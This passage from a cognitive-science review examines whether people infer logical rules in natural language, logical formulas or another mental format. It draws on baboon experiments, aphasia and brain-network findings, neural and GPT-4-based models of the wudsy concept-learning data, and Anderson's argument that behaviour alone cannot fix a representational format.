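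Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, concludes that animals and children without language probably do not make logical inferences at all. Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues reported in 2021 that baboons can reason "A or B; not A; therefore B", but a commentary, *Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive “Or” Relations?*, objects that the baboons showed only half of the logic of exclusive "or". They appeared to infer that B was true when they learned that A was false, but did not infer that B was false when they learned that A was true. Children between two and a half and four showed the same pattern.

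This shows that the baboons did not understand that exactly one of the two possibilities was true. It does not show that they lacked "or", because in its ordinary logical sense "A or B" allows both to be true. An animal that had this "or" would behave as the baboons did, and so would one that thought "maybe A" and "maybe B" separately.

Research on "not" is more promising. Dautriche, Buccola and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for compositionality in baboons (Papio papio)*, trained 24 baboons to look at a cue on a touch screen and then choose one of two objects. When the correct object matched the cue, such as a yellow object after a yellow circle, the baboons took an average of 17 blocks of 16 trials to learn. When the correct object was the one that did not match, they took 53 blocks. When the link between cue and object was arbitrary, as when a yellow circle meant a certain shape, they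 took 87. At first, the baboons tended to choose the matching object, which should have made the non-matching rule especially hard. They still learned it faster than the arbitrary one, as if they could use the idea "not yellow".

With only two colours, though, "not yellow" picked out the same objects as "purple". In a second experiment, the researchers used three objects and a sign for "not", made of four white crosses around the cue. A U shape meant "choose the U", and a U shape with crosses meant "choose something else". Six baboons learned this. They then needed 72 blocks to learn a new pair of cues when the crosses kept their meaning, and 226 to learn a new pair when the meanings were reversed. Three of the six reached the limit of 4,000 trials on the reversed pair.

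The difference suggests that the baboons had learned what the crosses meant and could apply this to a new cue. Dautriche and colleagues cannot entirely rule out the simpler explanation that the crosses may just have helped the animals notice when their habit of choosing the matching object would fail. In the reversed pair, that habit failed for the cue without crosses. Later results also call for caution. In *Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization*, Reboul, Claidière and colleagues trained baboons to match objects by either shape or colour, depending on a symbol. In three experiments, the animals did not extend the rules beyond the combinations they had practised. They did better only in a fourth, in which they relearned the task and the rule stayed the same.

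Baboons also share a human preference for certain kinds of rule. In *Constraints on the lexicons of human languages have cognitive roots* (2019), Emmanuel Chemla, Dautriche and colleagues found that baboons learn a rule covering an unbroken range, such as "between 40 and 80 per cent red", more easily than one with a gap, such as "about 30 per cent red, or else completely red". Researchers had earlier used this preference in people to explain which meanings words such as quantifiers tend to have. If baboons have it too, languages probably have words for the kinds of rule that primates already find easy, rather than the preference coming from language.

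### From a separate network to a separate format

Kean and colleagues conclude that logical reasoning seems to have its own format, distinct from natural language. Their results show that it takes place largely outside the language network, but this does not by itself show that its format is different. The brain could use sentence-like structures in one region to understand speech and in another to find rules.

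Their case for a different format therefore depends partly on an argument about language. Sentences are often vague or ambiguous, and someone drawing a logical conclusion needs to know exactly what the premises are. Ellis avoids this problem by translating English into Python. Vagueness and ambiguity are good reasons for a designer to choose another format, but human reasoning might have evolved to use a less precise one.

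Activity in the multiple demand network does not identify the format either. The network is active when people do arithmetic or read computer code, which might suggest that it works with symbols. But it is also active when people remember the positions of squares, the task the researchers used to locate it, so it might equally work with something like pictures. Kean and colleagues suggest that people might build a picture-like model of a problem, reuse a template from an earlier one, or manipulate abstract symbols. They consider probabilistic programs perhaps the most promising format, and Fedorenko tells Nautilus that this is the field's current best guess. The support for that guess comes from models of behaviour, since the study did not compare these formats.

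A more direct test would look for the parts of a rule in brain activity. If people represent rules as programs, the pattern of activity for "reverse the list" should reappear when the rule is "reverse the list, then add one". Kean (2026) lists two papers in preparation that may help, one on how the brain carries out induction and one on why language is an "impoverished format for thought".

The patients' sketches and gestures do not reveal the format of their thoughts, because people can sketch a thought that was not a picture. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, makes a similar point and asks what a code for rules could look like if nobody designed it. In Capone's simulation, one neural network receives examples of a hidden change to a coloured grid and sends a message of eight symbols. A second network receives only the message and a new grid,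 and has to make the same change to that grid. The symbols have no meaning at the start, and training rewards the first network when the second succeeds.

The networks developed a code that partly worked. On three-step changes that were not in its training, the second network produced exactly the right grid 16 per cent of the time, and 19 per cent with a more informative kind of training. A version that could send any list of numbers instead of symbols also reached 19 per cent. When Capone swapped messages between problems, performance collapsed, so the messages did carry information about the rules.

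Yet the code rarely reused its parts as a language does. In a language, the message for "rotate, then recolour" would contain the message for "rotate", but this kind of reuse occurred in only 2 to 4 per cent of cases, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. A code made of separate symbols can therefore convey rules without the reusable parts that a language of thought requires. The networks are a poor model of G.S., who solved nearly every problem, and networks whose code had reusable parts might have done better. But the results show that ruling out English is not enough to establish a language of thought.

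### A retreat to deeper structure

Someone who believes that people think in natural language could accept all these findings and adopt a more abstract position. On this view, the language network only converts sentences into thoughts and back. The thoughts have the underlying structure of sentences, such as the Logical Form Carruthers appeals to, without the sounds and perhaps without the words. G.S. and S.A. would then still have this structure, but would have lost the ability to get to it from a sentence.

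Kean and colleagues' results count against one version of this idea, in which people infer rules with the same grammatical structures they use in language and process them in the same part of the brain. The language network responds strongly to grammatical structure, not just to the sounds or letters of words, so it should have been much more active when people inferred rules. Anyone who still thinks people use these structures to infer rules must therefore say that the structures also exist elsewhere in the brain.

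The study does not rule this out. Its deduction task even fits the idea, since Kean and colleagues suppose that the language network extracts the basic structure of each problem and passes it to the areas that solve it. They do not know what format the structure is in when it reaches those areas.

But this revised view loses most of what made the original distinctive. A structure that needs no words, survives the loss of grammar and operates outside the language network is very similar to what Fodor proposed. The revised view remains a different theory only if it connects this structure to the languages people speak. For example, it could predict that speakers of different languages find different rules easy, or that people need to learn a language before they can think this way.

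The prediction about learning is the more important one, because studies of adults who lose their language late in life cannot test it. The most relevant evidence would come from people who grew up without a full language. Lupyan notes that deaf children without access to a conventional sign language have difficulty with some spatial tasks and with understanding what others believe, and that people without number words struggle to represent exact numbers, but these findings do not test rule induction. A version of the wudsy task could, because it uses coloured shapes and needs no numerals. If people without a conventional language learned "blue" but could not learn "blue or a circle", however many examples they saw, that would be good evidence that language supplies part of the format.

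## What a model's fit to human learning shows about format

When Piantadosi and colleagues published the wudsy data, they challenged supporters of other approaches, such as neural networks, to predict people's answers better than a logical learner could. They expected this to be especially hard for networks, because people learn the rules from few examples and can change their minds after a single example. The model in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, whose hypotheses are in English, and the tuned network in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* have since done well on the same data.

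### Three models of the same learners

| Model | Format | Fitted to people's answers | Data used | Proposals | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piantadosi and colleagues, Boolean | Logical formulas | 27 parameters | Boolean concepts, 25 sets | 100,000 for each number of sets seen | 0.88 |
| Piantadosi and colleagues, with quantifiers | Logical formulas | 41 parameters | All concepts, 25 sets | 100,000 for each number of sets seen | 0.66 |
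| Ellis | English sentences, translated into Python | 384 weights in the prior, and a few other settings | All concepts, first 15 sets | 100 after each set | 0.81 |
| Loo and colleagues | Connection strengths | About 2% of the network's parameters | All concepts, 25 sets | None | 0.85 |

In every case, the researchers fitted the model to one of the two sequences for each concept and tested it on the other, but the R² figures are not directly comparable. The highest, 0.88, covers only the Boolean concepts, which are easier for both people and models. The network's figure is slightly higher than the English model's, but it covers 25 sets rather than 15, and the last ten are probably easier to predict because people who have found the rule agree with one another.

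Much of the gap between 0.66 for logic and 0.81 for English seems unrelated to format. The logical learner that Ellis used for comparison had the best language with quantifiers from the original study, and it scored only somewhat below 0.81 on the same 15 sets. It made ten times as many proposals after each set as in the original analysis, and it was run on a shorter stretch of data. Loo and colleagues, who used this learner's predictions as a baseline, also warn that its R² differs from the published one.

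Chance also limits every model's score. About 22 people answered each question in a test sequence, and another 22 would have given slightly different answers. If the true share of "yes" answers averages a half and varies between objects with a standard deviation of 0.3, even a perfect model would reach an R² of only about 0.93. Part of the variation the models leave unexplained is therefore noise, not evidence that they have the wrong format.

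All these figures also describe group averages, whereas format is a fact about an individual mind. An average can look the same whether each person weighs many rules or follows just one. Piantadosi and colleagues modelled the averages and deliberately left open how many rules a person considers at once.

### How one format can imitate another

Loo and colleagues argue that researchers should judge all models by the same standard. Researchers had treated the good fit of logical models as evidence that those models describe how people infer rules, so they should treat an equal or better fit by a network the same way. This is fair, but if models with three different formats all fit well, a good fit cannot show which format people use.

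Psychologists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether the mind stores a mental image as something like a picture or as a set of abstract statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle the matter, because a theory predicts behaviour only when it combines a format with processes that use it, and changing the processes can cancel out the effect of changing the format.

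In one of Anderson's examples, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. They take longer the further the letter is from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. A theory without mental pictures can also predict this pattern.

| Step | Picture theory | Description theory |
|---|---|---|
| Take in the letter | Store a grid of filled and empty cells | Store a list of the letter's lines, with their lengths, angles and tilt |
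| Turn it upright | Rotate the grid by a small angle, and repeat | Change the figure for the tilt by a small amount, and repeat |
| Answer | Compare the cells with those of a stored upright letter | Compare the list with the list for a stored upright letter |

The two theories predict the same answers and response times if each small step takes equally long in both. Anderson considers it no more arbitrary to assume that a number changes slowly than to assume that a mental picture turns slowly.

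The general proof follows the same pattern. Let T be the picture theory's way of changing a representation and D its way of choosing a response. Let f translate each picture into a description, and f⁻¹ translate it back. The description theory can then use

T* = f T f⁻¹ and D* = D f⁻¹

where the operations apply from right to left. In words, T* turns the description back into a picture, changes the picture as the rival theory would, and describes the result. D* turns the final description back into a picture and responds to that. Each translation cancels the one before it, so the responses are identical.

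One could object that a theory that predicted a result deserves more credit than one adjusted afterwards to fit it. Anderson replies that the prediction never came from the format alone, so the credit goes to the format and process together. Theories of the mind are still testable on this account, because a complete model can turn out to be wrong, along with every model that makes the same predictions.

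Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusion. Hayes-Roth rejected the assumption that the states of rival theories can always be reversibly translated into each other, and argued that differences in representation can produce qualitative differences in performance. The point about translation matters for rule learning because if a learner's format cannot express the difference between two rules, no process that works only on that format can recover it.

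Anderson also conceded that the proof shows only that an imitation exists. If the simplest imitation had to translate everything back and forth, we would have a good reason to prefer the original. But simplicity is partly a matter of taste, and Anderson thought that only decisive physiological evidence could show whether the mind uses pictures or descriptions.

Fodor's co-author Pylyshyn was more hopeful about behavioural evidence. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he thought the main evidence for choosing between rival programs was "relative complexity evidence", meaning how much more time or effort some problems take than others. Such evidence can be useful only if a theory specifies in advance how much time or effort its basic steps take. Otherwise, Anderson's imitation can match any response times, because its author can assume that the extra steps are fast enough.

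In the wudsy data, the NAND language fitted people's answers poorly because it makes common rules long and the model gives long rules a lower prior. But a modeller could give (NAND (NAND A A) (NAND B B)) the prior that the richer language gives to "A or B", and do the same for every other rule. The two learners would then make identical predictions. The original result therefore counts against NAND combined with a preference for short formulas, not against NAND alone. It is still informative, because the only reason to copy another language's prior formula by formula is to imitate that language. The choice is less clear when both formats have a natural prior of their own, as English and logic do.

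### What it means to call the format English

Ellis's model already contains two formats, sentences and programs, so it needs no separate imitation. As Ellis points out, one can read it as a program learner in which each program's prior is the sum of the priors of the sentences that translate into it.

Suppose that "the largest objects" has a prior of 0.04, "the biggest objects" 0.03 and "objects that no other object exceeds in size" 0.01, and that all three translate into the same program. The program's prior is their sum, 0.08. If the labels so far have a likelihood of 0.5 under that program, multiplying each sentence's prior by the likelihood gives 0.02, 0.015 and 0.005, which add up to 0.04. Multiplying the program's prior by the likelihood also gives 0.04. The same holds for every other program, so a learner who weighs sentences and a learner who weighs programs will give every object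 the same probability of being wudsy. The program learner must also get its candidates from the same source as the sentence learner.

Calling the model's format English therefore describes where its prior and proposals come from. The model's good fit is evidence that people's expectations about rules resemble what English speakers tend to say, but not that the hypotheses people test are sentences.

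The label would mean more if the wording of a hypothesis still mattered after it was translated into code. In Ellis's model it does not, because GPT-4 writes each new batch of rules from the labelled examples without seeing its earlier sentences. In the model by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, GPT-4 reads the current hypotheses before revising them, so two wordings of the same rule could lead to different rules later.

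An experiment could look for this in people by suggesting a rule to participants in one of two wordings, contradicting it with the next example, and recording which rule each group tried next. To separate the effect of the English wording from that of the logical formula, both wordings would have to correspond to the same formula, as "the only blue object" and "the lone blue object" do. "Not small" and "medium or large" would be a poor pair because they correspond to different formulas.

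### Observations that could separate the views

Anderson's translation fails when one format lacks a distinction that the other makes, so a rule that people learn but a model cannot express is strong evidence against that model. Ellis ran such a test with the "majority colour" and "least common colour" rules, but the result counts against one list of primitives, not against logical formats in general. In 2025, Loo and colleagues tested their network on the same two rules, and it performed poorly. A network has no list of primitives to inspect, so it is hard to tell whether it cannot represent these rules or only assigns them a low probability.

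The opposite test would use rules that people learn easily but struggle to put into English, perhaps about the shapes of handwritten characters. Piriyakulkij and colleagues doubt that their own model explains fast learning that people cannot put into words. The wudsy concepts are of little use for this test because Piantadosi and colleagues chose them partly for their concise descriptions in natural language. Those descriptions give any model with English hypotheses an advantage it might not have with other concepts.

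When the rule is an exclusive-or, such as "circle or blue, but not both", different hypotheses produce different mistakes. Someone who has settled on "circle or blue" will be wrong only about blue circles, which make up 3 of the 27 kinds of object. Someone who strings features together will be wrong about other objects. GPT-4's final rule for this concept in the 2025 study was that wudsy things are circles that are either large and green or medium and yellow. It leaves out 10 of the 12 kinds of object that are wudsy, yet it matched 71 per cent of the known labels. The logical learner found a correct rule by using "if and only if".

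The original study compared how well whole languages predicted people's answers to such concepts, and the differences were small. Loo and colleagues consider it an open question whether people's own rules contain anything like exclusive-or or only approximate it with simpler operations. Checking which objects each participant got wrong in the existing data would help to distinguish a rule with "or" from a string of features, but would be less useful for choosing between English and logic. A learner who thinks in English might be unsure about blue circles because "or" is ambiguous, and a learner who thinks in logic might be equally unsure because they have not yet ruled out either of two precise formulas.

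**The rules that learners report.** Participants' written rules in the wudsy experiment were too ambiguous to analyse. Loo and colleagues suggest that clearer instructions or higher pay might produce more precise rules, which researchers could compare with each participant's answers, as in the 2025 study of GPT-4. Researchers have already analysed participants' written rules in other tasks, such as the one with magic eggs.

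People have to report their rules in a language whatever format they think in, so even an accurate report would not reveal that format. We might learn more from how having to report affects learning. GPT-4 became less accurate when it had to state a rule before labelling the objects. If people already hold their hypotheses as sentences, writing them down should take little effort and change little. If they have to translate from another format, stating the rule may disrupt their learning or push them towards rules that are easy to say. We can't tell which is true from the wudsy data, because the experimenters always asked for descriptions after the same three sets. A new experiment would need one group that writes rules and another that never does.

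Researchers have tested for order effects in how people learn number concepts, and in 2026 Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced the results with a model whose hypotheses are written in English and code. But Thaker and colleagues had already built their own model of the experiment. Both models keep a limited pool of hypotheses, so the order effects are better evidence that people consider few hypotheses at a time than that those hypotheses are in English.

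The wudsy experiment did not test order, because its two sequences for each concept contained different sets of objects. Ellis lists order effects among the likely reasons the English model does not fit the data better. An experiment to reveal format would begin with examples that suggest a rule that is short in one format and long in the other. "The majority colour" is a short phrase in English, but a long formula for a logical learner that has to build it from counting operations. The English format predicts that people would readily adopt this rule and keep it after it stopped fitting. If they did, a defender of logic would have to add a primitive for "majority" to explain this behaviour.

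**Speakers of different languages.** Suppose one language has separate everyday words for "or" and "one or the other but not both", while another uses a single word for both. If people state hypotheses in the language they speak, speakers of the first language should find exclusive-or rules easier, relative to ordinary "or" rules, than speakers of the second. The comparison has to be relative because the groups might also differ in schooling or experience with such tasks. The three models in the table provide no evidence on this, since they all use the same participants' answers and none of the studies compares speakers of different languages.

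A difference between the groups would not be conclusive either. In Tano and colleagues' experiment with coloured lights, a few minutes of practice with exclusive-or made later rules of that kind easier, and a lifetime of using a word for it might likewise make a symbol for it in an inner language easier to use. A stricter test would randomly assign bilingual participants to do the whole task in one of their two languages, so that both groups had the same history of practice. If exclusive-or were equally hard in both languages, that would count against the view that people frame their hypotheses in whichever language they are using.
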